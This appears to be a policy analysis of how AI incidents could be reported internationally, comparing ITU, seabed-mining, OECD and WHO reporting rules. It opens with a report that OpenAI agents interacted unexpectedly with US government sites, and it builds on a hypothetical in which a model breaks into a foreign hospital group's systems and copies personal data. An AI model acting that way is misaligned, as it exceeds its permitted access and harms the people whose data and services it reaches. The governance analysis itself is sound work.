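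A home government can be unaware of incidents on its own websites, and it cannot delay a report that the company has not yet written. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with sites run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and with Census Bureau data. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reported that OpenAI found this during a review of its models' behaviour and saw no sign that the agents had reached non-public information at the commission. The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) reported that the incidents took place without the company's knowledge. Sam Altman said OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing AI incidents.

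Governments may take longer than the two days in the illustration. That figure comes from offices that handle a familiar kind of event under a 24-hour rule, and an AI agency preparing its first international notice could be much slower. The closest evidence comes from Australia, the affected state in the Medicare case. According to an Information Age timeline based on documents the government tabled in parliament, the agency responsible for Medicare took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email and five days to confirm the weakness. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

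A might have less reason to hurry than Australia did. If clearance in A took nine days, reporting directly to the international body would cut the slow developer's delay by about a tenth and the fast developer's by more than nine-tenths.

An average delay also leaves out the worst outcome, in which A never approves the notice. In the survey by Packer and colleagues, 5% of respondents said their office had at some point decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency. Some of the reasons were innocent, such as a local outbreak with no risk of spreading abroad, but one respondent wrote "maybe fear of its impact". The direct route may therefore do more to prevent missing reports than to speed up reporting, at least while developers take weeks to find and report incidents.

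### What the detour can add

A government can improve a report as well as delay it. Under the nuclear convention, states pass on weather forecasts, environmental monitoring results and details of protective measures outside the plant, much of which the plant's operator may not have. In the hospital case, A's intelligence services might know that a criminal group was already exploiting the same weakness, and A's agency could ask other developers in the country whether their models had done anything similar. This information would make the warning much more useful to C.

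Governments may need prompting to do this kind of work for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examined twenty jurisdictions outside the US and China and found no reporting duty that required anyone to combine reports from different developers. A failure that appears in several companies' models might look minor in each company's report.

Checking for errors is also useful, because an engineer reading logs at night might mistake a decoy server for a real hospital, and a false alarm could lead C to take working systems offline. Lencucha and Bandara note that relying on sources other than governments, as WHO sometimes does, raises problems of validity and reliability. But a recipient can sometimes act before it finishes checking. In the Medicare case, staff were strengthening the system's security while they confirmed that the weakness was real.

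A's power to order a shutdown is a strong reason for the developer to tell A quickly, but a much weaker reason to let A decide whether anyone else is told, because A can order the shutdown in the same hour that the alerting body reads the developer's alert. A can also consult its intelligence services after the alert has gone out, and their findings can follow in a second message.

Error-checking is the only benefit of the detour that requires the report to stop in A before it goes further. But clearance, as Wilson and colleagues describe it, involves checking for embarrassment as well as mistakes, so a true report can fail because it is embarrassing. C and the alerting body would find it hard to tell whether A was holding a report for that reason or because it was doubtful.

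Governments could speed up clearance. Wilson and colleagues suggest that WHO share examples of laws and agreements between ministries that help focal points get approval, or work despite having no authority over other departments. A could pass a law allowing its AI agency to send urgent alerts abroad without asking anyone. The record in health is not encouraging, though. Packer and colleagues point out that experts had raised the focal points' lack of authority nearly a decade earlier. In January 2021, the chair of a committee reviewing the Regulations was still telling WHO's Executive Board that the focal points' limited authority and status often led to delays.

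Under a 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, described in the mapping, a defined class of AI providers now reports serious incidents directly to the AI Office instead of through member states, with the same deadlines as before. So governments will sometimes give up their role in passing on reports, but these governments gave it up to a body they already share, which has the power to fine the companies concerned.

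### Countries where the route has no beginning

The home-government route also assumes that developers must report incidents to their government, which many countries don't require. As of 30 July 2026, eight of the twenty jurisdictions in the mapping had no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had one only through EU law, so half the sample had no reporting duty of its own. The researchers recorded an absence only after completing a set search of a country's AI rules, so a recorded absence is good evidence, but not proof, that the country's law contains no such duty.

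Elsewhere, reporting duties often fall on someone other than the company that built the model. South Korea has binding rules for developers of general-purpose AI, but its only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Israel's provisions cover financial bodies and organisations that use AI systems. Outside the EU, the researchers found no binding duty in force for developers to report serious AI incidents.

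Many of the rules also lack a deadline or a stated consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 reporting provisions in the mapping, 19 have no stated consequence, and only three have both a consequence and a deadline. Two of these are in EU law, and the other is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report adverse events involving generative AI. It is hard to say when someone has broken a duty that has no fixed period, as with "forthwith" in the nuclear convention.

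Some countries instead rely on channels they built for cyberattacks, data breaches or financial crime. The officials who run these channels already know the firms and have powers over them. But an AI incident may not trigger any of them if it involves no leaked personal data, interrupted service or suspicious payment. In the hospital case, the model did copy personal data, but a data-breach law in C might require a report from the hospital, which doesn't know about the break-in, rather than from the developer, which does.

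These gaps don't describe the home states of most frontier developers, because the sample excludes the US and China. They matter more for cloud providers, which rent out computers in many other countries, and for developers that may reach the frontier later. Canada, for example, is home to Cohere, a developer of general-purpose models that the researchers placed below the frontier on estimated computing power. Canada has a body that evaluates AI but doesn't require developers to send it incident reports.

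If a Canadian developer's model broke into a hospital's computer systems abroad, the home-government route would work only if the developer chose to tell the Canadian government and the government chose to notify the international alerting body. The direct route would depend only on the developer choosing to report. But the alerting body still could not make the developer report unless Canadian law, or a treaty Canada had joined, required it.

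## How firms gain standing at an international body

A company that reports directly to an international body is writing to an organisation whose members are states. Some treaty bodies have no procedure for acting on company reports. The IAEA, for example, has none for reports from nuclear plant operators. Other treaty bodies have given companies a role.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states, coordinates the use of radio frequencies and sets technical standards for communications networks. It also admits companies as Sector Members, which take part in the work of its radiocommunication, standardisation and development sectors. Anyone wanting to give AI companies a formal place in an alerting body would probably look first at the ITU's rules.

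### Three ways into the ITU

Under Article 19 of the *Convention of the International Telecommunication Union* (ITU), a company ordinarily applies through its own government and needs its state's approval. No. 229 covers telecoms operators, scientific or industrial organisations and financial institutions. Under No. 233, the government forwards their approved requests to the Secretary-General, who heads the ITU's staff. No. 230 covers other entities "dealing with telecommunication matters". Their requests follow a procedure set by the ITU's Council, a smaller group of member states that supervises the organisation between its main conferences.

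Governments added two quicker procedures in 1998. One of them, No. 234A, lets a company write straight to the Secretary-General, but only if its government has told the ITU that companies under its jurisdiction may do so. The Secretary-General publishes a list of the governments that have given this permission.

Under No. 234B, the Secretary-General checks that the company's purposes fit those of the ITU, then invites the company's government to approve the application. If the government raises no objection within four months, the Secretary-General sends a reminder by telegram. If another four months pass without an objection, the application counts as approved. This is a no-objection rule, under which a state's silence for a fixed time counts as consent. If the government objects, the Secretary-General invites the company to take the matter up with the government, and Article 19 provides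 no appeal.

A government can also give up its say over individual applications by authorising the Secretary-General, under No. 234C, to approve any application from a company under its jurisdiction.

| Procedure | Who sends the application to the ITU | What happens if the home state does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Nos. 229, 230, 233 and 234) | The home state | The application never reaches the ITU |
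| Direct (Nos. 234A and 234B) | The company, if its state allows direct applications | The company gets in after two periods of four months |
| Delegated (No. 234C) | The company | The Secretary-General can approve the application alone |

The no-objection rule therefore helps a company only if its government has already chosen to allow direct applications. A government that has never done so can keep a company out by ignoring it. The rule is useful when officials are slow, but not when the government opposes direct applications. Its eight-month limit may be tolerable for a membership application, but an alert would need a limit measured in hours.

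Under No. 240, a company may later leave, or its state may withdraw it "where appropriate", and either decision takes effect after six months. The Council sets the criteria for removing companies that the Secretary-General approved under the delegated procedure. If an alerting body used the same withdrawal rule as No. 240, A could start removing a developer that had embarrassed it, but the developer would keep its place for another six months.

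### What a Sector Member gets

Each ITU member state has one vote, and Sector Members have none. The ITU's *Participation of observers in conferences, assemblies and meetings of the Union* (2006), a resolution of its governing conference, describes the right to vote as "strictly limited to Member States". Under a small exception in the Convention, if a state sends no officials to certain meetings, such as the assembly that oversees technical standards, its telecoms operators may together cast the state's single vote.

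Companies have more influence over technical work. They and states choose the questions that study groups (the ITU's working groups of experts) will examine. A recommendation that a study group adopts can take effect without a formal consultation of governments if it is purely technical, but not if it has policy or regulatory implications or if there is any doubt about its scope. Under similar rules, AI developers could help write a standard format for alerts, but states would decide who had to send them.

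At the ITU's treaty conferences on radio, Sector Members attend only as observers. The 2006 resolution lets them sit in plenary meetings and receive the documents, and the chair may ask them for information or a statement, but they may not join the debate. UN agencies, by contrast, can ask to speak. If states held a meeting like this about the break-in at the hospital group in C, an engineer from the developer could attend with the model's logs but could not discuss them unless the chair asked.

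Members choose how many units of contribution to pay. A company's unit costs a fifth of a state's, and most companies must pay for at least half a unit. The minimum is lower in the Development Sector, where companies from developing countries can pay for as little as a sixteenth of a unit. A company may pay for more than 40 units, but this doesn't give it a vote. Companies that want to follow only one study group can join as Associates, on terms that the Council sets, but they take no part in the group's decisions.

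The cloud providers Microsoft and Huawei have taken part in the ITU as Sector Members. It is less certain that OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell models rather than network capacity, have ever applied. They might qualify as industrial organisations under No. 229 if the US approved and their purposes fitted the ITU's.

The ITU does not receive AI incident reports, and its member states gave no public sign of wanting it to when they met in Doha in November 2026. The AI priorities they agreed on, listed in Gibson (2026), *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, cover secure and interoperable use, international standards, and help for developing countries in building skills. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 158 states signed the conference's Final Acts, but only authorised ITU users can read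 them, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the conference changed Article 19. CircleID also describes a dispute before the conference over how large a role the ITU should have in governing the internet. States that disagree about this may be no keener to give it a role in AI incidents.

### Who can complain about interference

Membership matters for incident reporting only if it lets a member raise an alarm. In the ordinary work of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the closest parallel to an AI incident is harmful interference, where a transmitter in one country disrupts a radio service in another. A model's actions can also cross borders. The ITU notes that radio waves cross borders, but calls the management of radio frequencies "a sovereign matter for each Member".

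Under No. 173 of the ITU Convention, the Radiocommunication Bureau, which administers the radio rules, helps resolve harmful interference "at the request of one or more of the interested administrations". An administration is the government department or agency responsible for a country's obligations to the ITU. A satellite company that loses its signal is not an administration, even if it is a Sector Member, so it cannot make this request itself.

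The Radio Regulations, the treaty rules on the use of radio, contain the detailed procedure. The ITU's *Article 15 Interferences*, in an edition with amendments up to 2012, sends most complaints through governments. Suppose a transmitter in Spain drowns out a French station's signal at a receiving station in Italy. The Italian station gives the French one whatever information it has. If the case is serious enough, the Italian government informs the French government, which works out where the interference comes from and tells the Spanish government. The French government sends the details to the Bureau only if this fails or if it thinks doing so is necessary. It may also ask the Bureau to act.

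Some cases can move faster, but a government still has to start the process. When interference affects a safety service, the Italian government can contact the Spanish government directly. A government that can't find the source of interference on shortwave frequencies can urgently ask the Bureau for help, and the Bureau must immediately ask other governments or monitoring stations to assist. The Bureau then sends its conclusions to the government that complained and to the one it believes responsible, and asks the latter to act promptly. The ITU's *Submission by the Administration of France reporting on harmful interference* (2023) is an example of a government's complaint that went to the Radio Regulations Board, an elected panel that considers such cases.

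Spain must acknowledge a complaint as soon as possible, but under Article 15 doing so does not mean accepting responsibility. A similar rule for AI would be useful because a developer's lawyers would find it easier to confirm promptly that they had received a warning if their reply could not count as an admission.

Companies have a few ways to act directly. Article 15 lets the operators on each side settle a case between themselves if the governments concerned agree. The operators could often do this fastest because they control the equipment, but the Bureau would not be involved.

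Another provision comes closer to direct reporting. Where a specialised international organisation exists for a particular radio service, a report of an infraction may go to that organisation "at the same time as to the administration concerned". For aircraft radio, that organisation would presumably be the International Civil Aviation Organization. The provision doesn't limit the sender to governments, so a company could arguably use it to inform an international body without waiting for its government. But the provision doesn't require the organisation to act on the report, and it doesn't let the company start a case at the Bureau.

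A state could also let a company act on its behalf. No. 239 of the ITU Convention allows a Sector Member to act for the state that approved it, once the state has told the relevant ITU office. It is unclear whether this covers complaints about interference. If it does, a government could in effect approve its company's complaints in advance, which would remove most of the delay in going through the home government. The complaint would still belong to the state, which could presumably withdraw its permission.

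The ITU is good evidence that states will admit companies to a treaty body, let them shape technical standards and even count a state's silence as consent, but it is weak evidence that states will let companies raise alarms. If an AI alerting body copied the ITU closely, the developer in A could help design the form for reporting a break-in but would have to wait for A to submit the report.

### Seabed contractors report to the international body first

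A company can report to an international body without being a member, as the rules for deep-sea mining show. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Private companies explore there under contracts with the Authority, but they can't be members.

As at the ITU, a company needs a state's backing at the International Seabed Authority. The Authority's rules on exploring for polymetallic nodules (lumps of metal-rich rock on the seabed) require each contractor to have a sponsoring state throughout its contract. If the sponsor withdraws, the contractor normally has six months to find another, or the contract ends.

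A contractor doesn't need its sponsor's clearance to report an incident, however. Regulation 33 requires the contractor to report "promptly" in writing to the Authority's Secretary-General any incident that has caused, is causing or threatens serious harm to the marine environment. The regulation sets no deadline in hours. The Secretary-General must then notify the sponsoring state in writing, issue a general notification and report immediately to all the Authority's other members. The company therefore reports to the international body, which informs the home state.

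The same duty applies if the Secretary-General learns of the incident in some other way. A coastal state that expects serious harm in its own waters can also send its reasons to the Secretary-General, and the contractor and its sponsor can then examine the evidence and respond. In the hospital case, this would be like letting C take its suspicions to the alerting body without going through A.

Confidentiality doesn't have to prevent any of this. Contractors can designate data as confidential, in consultation with the Secretary-General, who then can't release it outside the Authority without their written consent. But they can't keep information confidential if the Authority needs it to write rules on safety or environmental protection, unless it concerns the design of their equipment. An AI alerting body could similarly tell other states about the weakness that a model exploited, because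 they need to know about it, while keeping confidential the details of how the developer built the model that they don't need, which is most of them.

The Authority also has draft rules for commercial mining. They are not in force, and IISD's *ISA Advances Talks on Exploitation Framework for Deep Seabed* reports that the Authority's Council was still negotiating them during its 2026 session. Regulation 34 of the February draft, the International Seabed Authority's *Further Revised Consolidated Text* (2026), would require a contractor to give immediate notice of an event to its sponsoring state, the Secretary-General and any neighbouring states likely to be affected. The contractor would also have to send the Secretary-General a written notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event. If the same rule applied to the break-in, the developer would tell the alerting body, A and C at the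 same time, and none of them would have to rely on another to pass the message on.

At least one small incident has tested the existing duty. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. is registered in and sponsored by Nauru, a Pacific island state, according to the International Seabed Authority's *ISA inspection report NORI mining collector system test* (2023). In October 2022, the company was testing equipment that lifts nodules to a ship, the *Hidden Gem*, when seawater containing sediment and bits of nodule spilled overboard. The company estimated that 48 to 72 cubic metres spilled over about eight hours. The dates below come from the International Seabed Authority's *Chronology of activities in 2021 to 2023* (2023).

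| Date | Days after the spill | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2022 | 0 | Seawater and sediment spilled from the ship |
| 28 October 2022 | 16 | The contractor's partner, Allseas, told the Authority's staff about it verbally |
| 4 November 2022 | 23 | The contractor sent a written notice, after the staff had asked for one |
| 18 November 2022 | 37 | The Authority's inspectors boarded the ship |
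| 1 May 2023 | 201 | The Authority published its investigation report |

A contractor took 16 days to first notify the International Seabed Authority of a spill, even though it reported directly to the Authority and not through a government. The contractor had judged the spill to be minor. In the Authority's *CARMU Investigation Report 01/2023* (2023), investigators agreed that the spill had caused no serious harm and found no breach of the rules, but they thought the contractor could reasonably have reported it within 24 to 48 hours.

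The contractor assessed its own incident before anyone else had heard of it, which is hard to avoid when a reporting rule covers only serious harm. Its assessment could have been wrong. Investigators found that the crew had not followed the company's procedure for assessing the event and could produce no written evidence of an assessment. Nobody had taken water samples or photographed the sediment as it dispersed, so an outside expert had to model 27 plausible scenarios to estimate how far it might have spread. Five scientists who reviewed the modelling agreed that the spill had done no serious harm, but noted how little data there was from the time.

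The spill resembles the Medicare breach, where the company itself caused the delay. A fixed deadline like the one in the draft mining rules might have made the contractor report sooner. But one minor spill during a test can't show how contractors would behave after a disaster.

The Authority also has powers that an AI alerting body would probably lack. Its contracts give inspectors access to ships and records, and three of its staff boarded the *Hidden Gem* three weeks after the first verbal notice. After a serious incident, the Secretary-General can impose temporary measures for up to 90 days, and the Council can order a contractor to suspend operations. Companies accept these powers because they can't get a contract otherwise.

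The seabed rules show that a firm can owe a duty directly to an international body while a state sponsors it, but the circumstances that made this acceptable are unusual. The deep seabed belongs to no state, so governments gave up relatively little control over their own territory when they let the International Seabed Authority deal directly with miners. AI developers work on land, under the laws of states A and B, and don't need an international licence. State A might resist accepting the same duty for a company on its own territory.

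### AI developers already report to the OECD

Some AI companies already send reports to an international body. In 2023, the G7 countries produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) explains that the G7 later asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, to find ways to monitor how companies apply the code. The resulting reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

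A company fills in an online questionnaire and submits it to the OECD without needing its government's approval. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the questionnaire's subjects, which include risk identification, information security, governance, AI safety research and the labelling of AI-generated content. Organisations can submit a report at any time, and the OECD encourages them to update it every year.

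Participation has grown since the first round, when 19 organisations reported, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By 19 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organisations, 35 of which had reported that year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the 35, and Amazon had filed a report in October 2025. When the OECD launched a simpler version of the framework in May 2026, it announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it (OECD, 2026). At least one of them, the French developer Mistral AI, had no report on the OECD's list six months later.

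Companies can file reports with the OECD even if their home state is not a member, as the Indian company Infosys has done. An alerting body could in principle also accept reports from developers whose governments had refused to join. At the ITU, by contrast, a company can't become a Sector Member without a member state's consent.

These are routine reports, however, not alerts, and an annual update would not help a hospital whose systems are open to attack. A government would much more readily let a company send out an account of its safety practices, which the company has written for the public anyway, than a notice that its model has just broken into a foreign hospital. The willingness of OpenAI and Anthropic to file routine reports is therefore weak evidence that they would send alerts, or that Washington would let them.

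The framework would also be a bad place to send an alert. The OECD does not check or edit the reports, and it publishes them in full. It tells organisations to leave out anything confidential or sensitive, which would rule out most of what C needs to know. If the developer in A ignored this instruction and described the weakness its model had used, criminals could read about it at the same time as the hospital.

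## How WHO takes in and checks reports from outside governments

A company can join the ITU but can't start a complaint there without a government. Companies can't be members of WHO, but anyone can send it a report of an outbreak, and WHO may act on that report. Before it acts, it has to ask the government concerned whether the report is true.

### Why the rules changed in 2005

Under the International Health Regulations of 1969, WHO relied on each government to report its own outbreaks. The rules eventually covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Broberg (2020), in *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)*, notes that governments often failed to report at all.

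WHO had begun to look for reports from outside governments well before the rules changed. In 1997 it set up a system for monitoring disease worldwide. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) describes how WHO staff checked the growing number of outbreak reports. They wanted to catch real outbreaks early and to spare countries the economic damage of false rumours.

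During the 2003 SARS outbreak, China at first reported very few cases, while sources inside and outside the country told WHO there were many more. As Davies (2017) recounts in *Infectious Disease Outbreak Response*, WHO used these reports to ask the Chinese government to check its figures, and rebuked it for not revealing the full extent of the outbreak. This was controversial at the time. China imprisoned a military hospital doctor who had contradicted the official figures for Beijing.

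Governments wrote the practice into the revised Regulations in 2005. They also replaced the list of three diseases with a duty to report any event that might become a public health emergency of international concern. The old list would not have covered SARS, which was a new disease. A list of reportable AI harms, like the one in the American state laws, could also fail to cover a new kind of incident.

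### What Articles 9, 10 and 11 allow

The current International Health Regulations include amendments that governments adopted in 2024. According to *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, although 11 countries rejected them. The full text is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

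Suppose a doctor emails WHO about a cluster of unexplained deaths that the country's government hasn't reported. Article 9 lets WHO take the email into account. The article doesn't limit who can send such a report, so a journalist, a laboratory or a company could also send one. WHO must then assess the report and tell the government of the country where the deaths are supposedly occurring about it. Before taking any action, WHO must consult that government and "attempt to obtain verification". Because WHO only has to attempt this, a government can't block action just by refusing to answer.

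The doctor can't be sure of anonymity before sending a report. Article 9 requires WHO to make the information available to states and allows it to keep the source confidential "only where it is duly justified". The Article doesn't define what counts as justified.

Under Article 10, WHO must ask the government to verify any report of a possible international emergency. Within 24 hours, the government must reply to the request, or at least acknowledge it, and send whatever public health information it has. WHO must also offer to help assess the danger, which can include organising a visit by international experts.

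If the government declines this help, the Regulations say that WHO "should" share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies doing so, while taking the government's views into account. Before the 2024 amendments, the word was "may". The new wording is stronger, but WHO still has some discretion, because the Regulations use "shall" for firm duties. Article 10 also sets no deadline for accepting or declining the offer, so a government can stall by not answering.

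Under Article 11, WHO must send all states, in confidence and as soon as possible, the information they need to respond to a public health risk. But it generally can't share what a government has told it unless, for example, WHO has declared an international emergency, WHO has confirmed that the disease has spread across borders, or the country can't contain the outbreak.

This restriction covers notifications and other reports from governments but doesn't mention unofficial reports, so WHO seems to have more freedom to pass on the doctor's email than a health ministry's notice. In either case, WHO must still consult the government about its plans to share the report. The difference gives governments a reason to report first, because notifying WHO gives them some control over who else finds out, which they may lose if they wait for a doctor to write in.

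A government can't veto the declaration of an emergency either. If it and WHO's Director-General don't agree within 48 hours on whether there is one, the Director-General decides through a procedure involving an expert committee. The Director-General can now act even before the committee meets. In May 2026, he declared an emergency over Ebola two days before its scheduled meeting. PHM (2026), the People's Health Movement's daily briefing on WHO's annual assembly, reports that this had never happened before.

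### From a rumour to a warning

WHO runs this system around the clock. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Software gathers news stories, social media posts and information from official websites, and partners email reports to dedicated accounts. Analysts compare a worrying item with other reports and with the usual pattern of disease in the area. Then they discard it, watch it for up to a week or two, or try to verify it.

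WHO screens out nearly all the information it scans. According to Hamblion's *IHR Operational Processes*, it scans about 60,000 pieces of information in an average month and finds about 1,000 relevant signals. It records 35 new events, sends states notices about 10 of them and publishes reports on five.

To verify a signal, WHO can formally ask the national focal point. It can also ask other UN agencies, aid groups or its own local staff, who work in 147 countries, territories and areas. In a hypothetical example from Hamblion and colleagues, an analyst reads a local news story about deaths from vomiting and diarrhoea and suspects cholera, which is unusual in that province. The next day, WHO's country office confirms the story with the health ministry, and the focal point sends a notification. An in-depth risk assessment takes another two or three days, during which WHO decides to inform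 all states through a secure website. A formal warning can therefore take three or four days even when everyone cooperates.

WHO can sometimes verify a report in hours. But *Embedding public health intelligence into the global public health architecture* (Saad Duque, Greene-Cramer and colleagues, 2024), written by WHO staff, lists verification as one of the steps that limit WHO's speed, especially in remote or war-torn areas. If a government is slow to confirm a report, WHO can rely on other organisations to do so, though it then has to weigh speed against the risk of being wrong.

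Some of the delay comes after verification. WHO sends a draft of its notice to the focal point to check for accuracy before posting it on the secure website. A public report takes longer because 10 to 50 people help write or approve it. WHO may need more time if the information is sensitive or hard to verify, but it can send urgent news in other ways while it finishes the report (Lata, Saad Duque and colleagues, 2024, *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally*).

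When WHO's Western Pacific office was tracking rumours of bird flu, it accepted that a rumour was false only after national authorities showed that they had investigated properly, according to *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1*. An AI alerting body could use the same rule. If A denied that a model had broken into the hospital group in C, A would have to explain how it had checked, for example by saying whether its officials had seen the developer's logs.

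### How often governments are first, and how fast they reply

A recent worldwide figure for the share of outbreaks that WHO first learns about from unofficial sources is hard to find, and the best recent count covers only the Americas. *Implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2024), by the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's contact point for the region, counted 118 events between July 2023 and March 2024 and recorded who reported each one first. National authorities were first for 94 of them, or 80%. Unofficial sources were first for at most the other 20%, because some of those reports could have come from other governments or international organisations.

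PAHO's staff screened about 1.64 million articles in this period and found 22 signals that needed verification, or about one for every 75,000 articles. An AI alerting body that received reports directly from developers would have much less to read, but it would miss whatever the developers left out.

The share could be higher outside the Americas. In 2025, WHO sent governments 255 verification requests and assessed 472 events worldwide, which suggests that it often hears about an event from someone other than the government. But dividing the first number by the second wouldn't give a share of outbreaks, because WHO may send several requests about one event or check a rumour without making a formal request.

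There are several figures for how quickly governments reply, and they measure different things.

| Period | Area | What happened to WHO's requests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Probably worldwide | 66% of replies arrived in "24-48hrs" | Hamblion |
| July 2023 to March 2024 | The Americas | Governments provided verification for 19 of 22 signals | PAHO |
| 2025 | Worldwide | Governments answered 61% of 255 requests within 24 hours | Ramakrishnan |

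The 2025 figure is the most useful because it covers the whole world and measures governments against the deadline in the Regulations. It also comes from WHO's own count of requests, whereas the focal point survey relied on officials' descriptions of their own habits. Ramakrishnan points out that WHO gave no information about the roughly 100 requests that governments didn't answer by the deadline, including whether they ever answered them. At the 2026 assembly, Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked WHO's member states for an explanation.

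The 2022 figure is probably global. It comes from a presentation on PAHO's website, but the presentation's author worked at WHO's headquarters and most of its other numbers are global. "24-48hrs" could mean any time up to 48 hours or only the second day. Either way, the figure can't show whether governments became slower between 2022 and 2025. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reports that delays in notification and verification continued in 2023, but gives no percentages.

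All these figures may make confirmation look quicker than it is, because it is unclear whether WHO counts a government's acknowledgement of its request as an answer. Acknowledging the request meets only part of the government's duty.

Averages also hide the governments that don't reply. In the Americas, Mexico verified all six of the signals that PAHO asked it about, while Venezuela verified none of its three. The numbers are small, but Venezuela's three were the only missing answers in the region. Because so many frontier AI developers are in the US or China, an alerting body would depend heavily on those two governments, and a good worldwide average wouldn't help if one of them never answered.

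### Wuhan, from 31 December 2019

WHO learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, when its China office found a notice on the website of the city's health commission. The same day, WHO's monitoring software picked up a report about them on ProMED, an email service that shares news of outbreaks. China's national government had not notified WHO.

According to its own chronology of the pandemic, WHO next asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January 2020 and repeated the request on 2 January. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, about two days after the first request, although Article 10 allows only one. WHO sent details to all states through its secure website on 5 January and issued its first public report the same day.

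WHO therefore learned of the outbreak on the day the news appeared, but needed three more days to get an answer from the government and five to send its formal warning. Looking beyond official notifications gained it at least three days, and possibly more, since China might have taken longer to report if WHO hadn't asked.

The Wuhan notice is limited evidence for reports from outside government because it came from a local health authority. It shows that WHO didn't have to wait for the national government, but it doesn't show that a doctor or a company could have raised the alarm alone. WHO's early awareness of the outbreak also did little about the delays before and after it. Broberg puts the first known infection in November or December, and WHO didn't declare an international emergency until 30 January.

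### The risk to people who report

Davies argues that the Regulations give WHO a right to receive unofficial reports but give nobody a right to send them. A government can still punish the sender under its own laws, and WHO cannot stop it.

One of her cases is Ali Mohamed Zaki, an Egyptian microbiologist who worked at a hospital in Saudi Arabia. In June 2012, Zaki couldn't identify the virus in a seriously ill patient. He sent samples to the Saudi health ministry and to a laboratory in the Netherlands, which in September found a new coronavirus, the cause of what is now called Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). Zaki told the Saudi government and ProMED about the finding on the same day, partly because he didn't trust the government to warn other countries before the annual pilgrimage to Mecca. His message helped doctors in the UK identify a patient with the virus that month. Zaki lost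 his job and his visa, and had to return to Egypt.

WHO didn't defend him. Davies quotes Margaret Chan, its Director-General at the time, advising governments to tell their scientists what to do "because you're the boss". In 2014, after health workers used social media to accuse the Saudi authorities of hiding cases, the health ministry warned that staff could go to prison for disclosing its information.

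Davies's other case is the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in 2014. The government published only laboratory-confirmed cases, which left out many suspected ones. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) said the outbreak was larger, and Guinea's president accused it of exaggerating to raise money. MSF also complained to WHO's regional office and headquarters, without success. An independent panel later concluded that WHO's response was ineffective because it had failed to listen to early warnings from MSF and others.

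Zaki's case is an imperfect test of Article 9 because he wrote to a public email list instead of asking WHO to protect his identity, so confidentiality couldn't have helped him. WHO could still have said publicly that he was right to report. In Guinea, the problem was that WHO didn't act on what it was told. The sender there was a large foreign charity that could keep working and complaining, while local organisations that challenged the government received harsher warnings.

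Davies also worries that Article 9 could make some governments more secretive, because they know their own doctors can go to WHO. Two outbreaks in countries with a record of repression can't show how common this is, although these are the countries where WHO most needs unofficial reports. She wants WHO to work with states and the UN's human rights office on clear rules for protecting people who report. The articles on reporting and verification, as amended in 2024, still leave WHO to decide when confidentiality is justified.

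### A company reporting on itself

Unlike a doctor who emails WHO about an outbreak, the developer in A would be admitting that its own product caused the harm if it reported the break-in at the hospital group in C. The basic claim is therefore fairly believable, because a company has little to gain from inventing a crime by its own model, although a story about a model clever enough to escape can also serve as advertising. The developer has more reason to play down how much the model copied or any earlier warnings that staff ignored.

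WHO can compare the doctor's account with reports from other hospitals, laboratories and newspapers. An AI alerting body might be able to investigate the break-in only by running technical checks on the developer's own logs.

The closest match to WHO's usual sources would be the developer's employees, victims such as Hugging Face, outside researchers and perhaps the cloud provider in B. A developer that wants to hide an incident won't report it directly, just as a government that wants to hide an outbreak won't notify WHO. WHO's experience therefore makes a stronger case for an alerting body that accepts reports from anyone than for one that hears only from developers.

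Asking governments to confirm reports would also use up some of the time the direct route saves. In the earlier illustration, a fast developer's report reached the alerting body after 19 hours directly or 67 hours through its government. If the body then gave A 24 hours to reply, as WHO's rules do, it could warn C after 43 hours, losing half of the 48-hour saving. If it waited two days for A, it would warn C no sooner than on the home-government route. Even so, the body would know about the break-in two days earlier, and A would know the body was waiting for an answer.

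The delay depends on which government the body has to ask. WHO asks the country where the event is happening, which for an outbreak is usually the one with the patients, the laboratories and the most to lose from bad publicity. In the AI case, the logs are in A, the machines are in B and the damage is in C. Under a rule that followed WHO's wording, the body would probably ask C, since the break-in happened on the hospital group's computers. The question would also warn C, which could check the hospital group's systems within hours and, as the victim, would have good reason to hurry. But C probably couldn't confirm which model was responsible.

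If the rule required the alerting body to contact A instead, C might hear nothing until A replied or the body gave up waiting. The body could avoid this by contacting both governments at once, asking C about the damage and A about the model.

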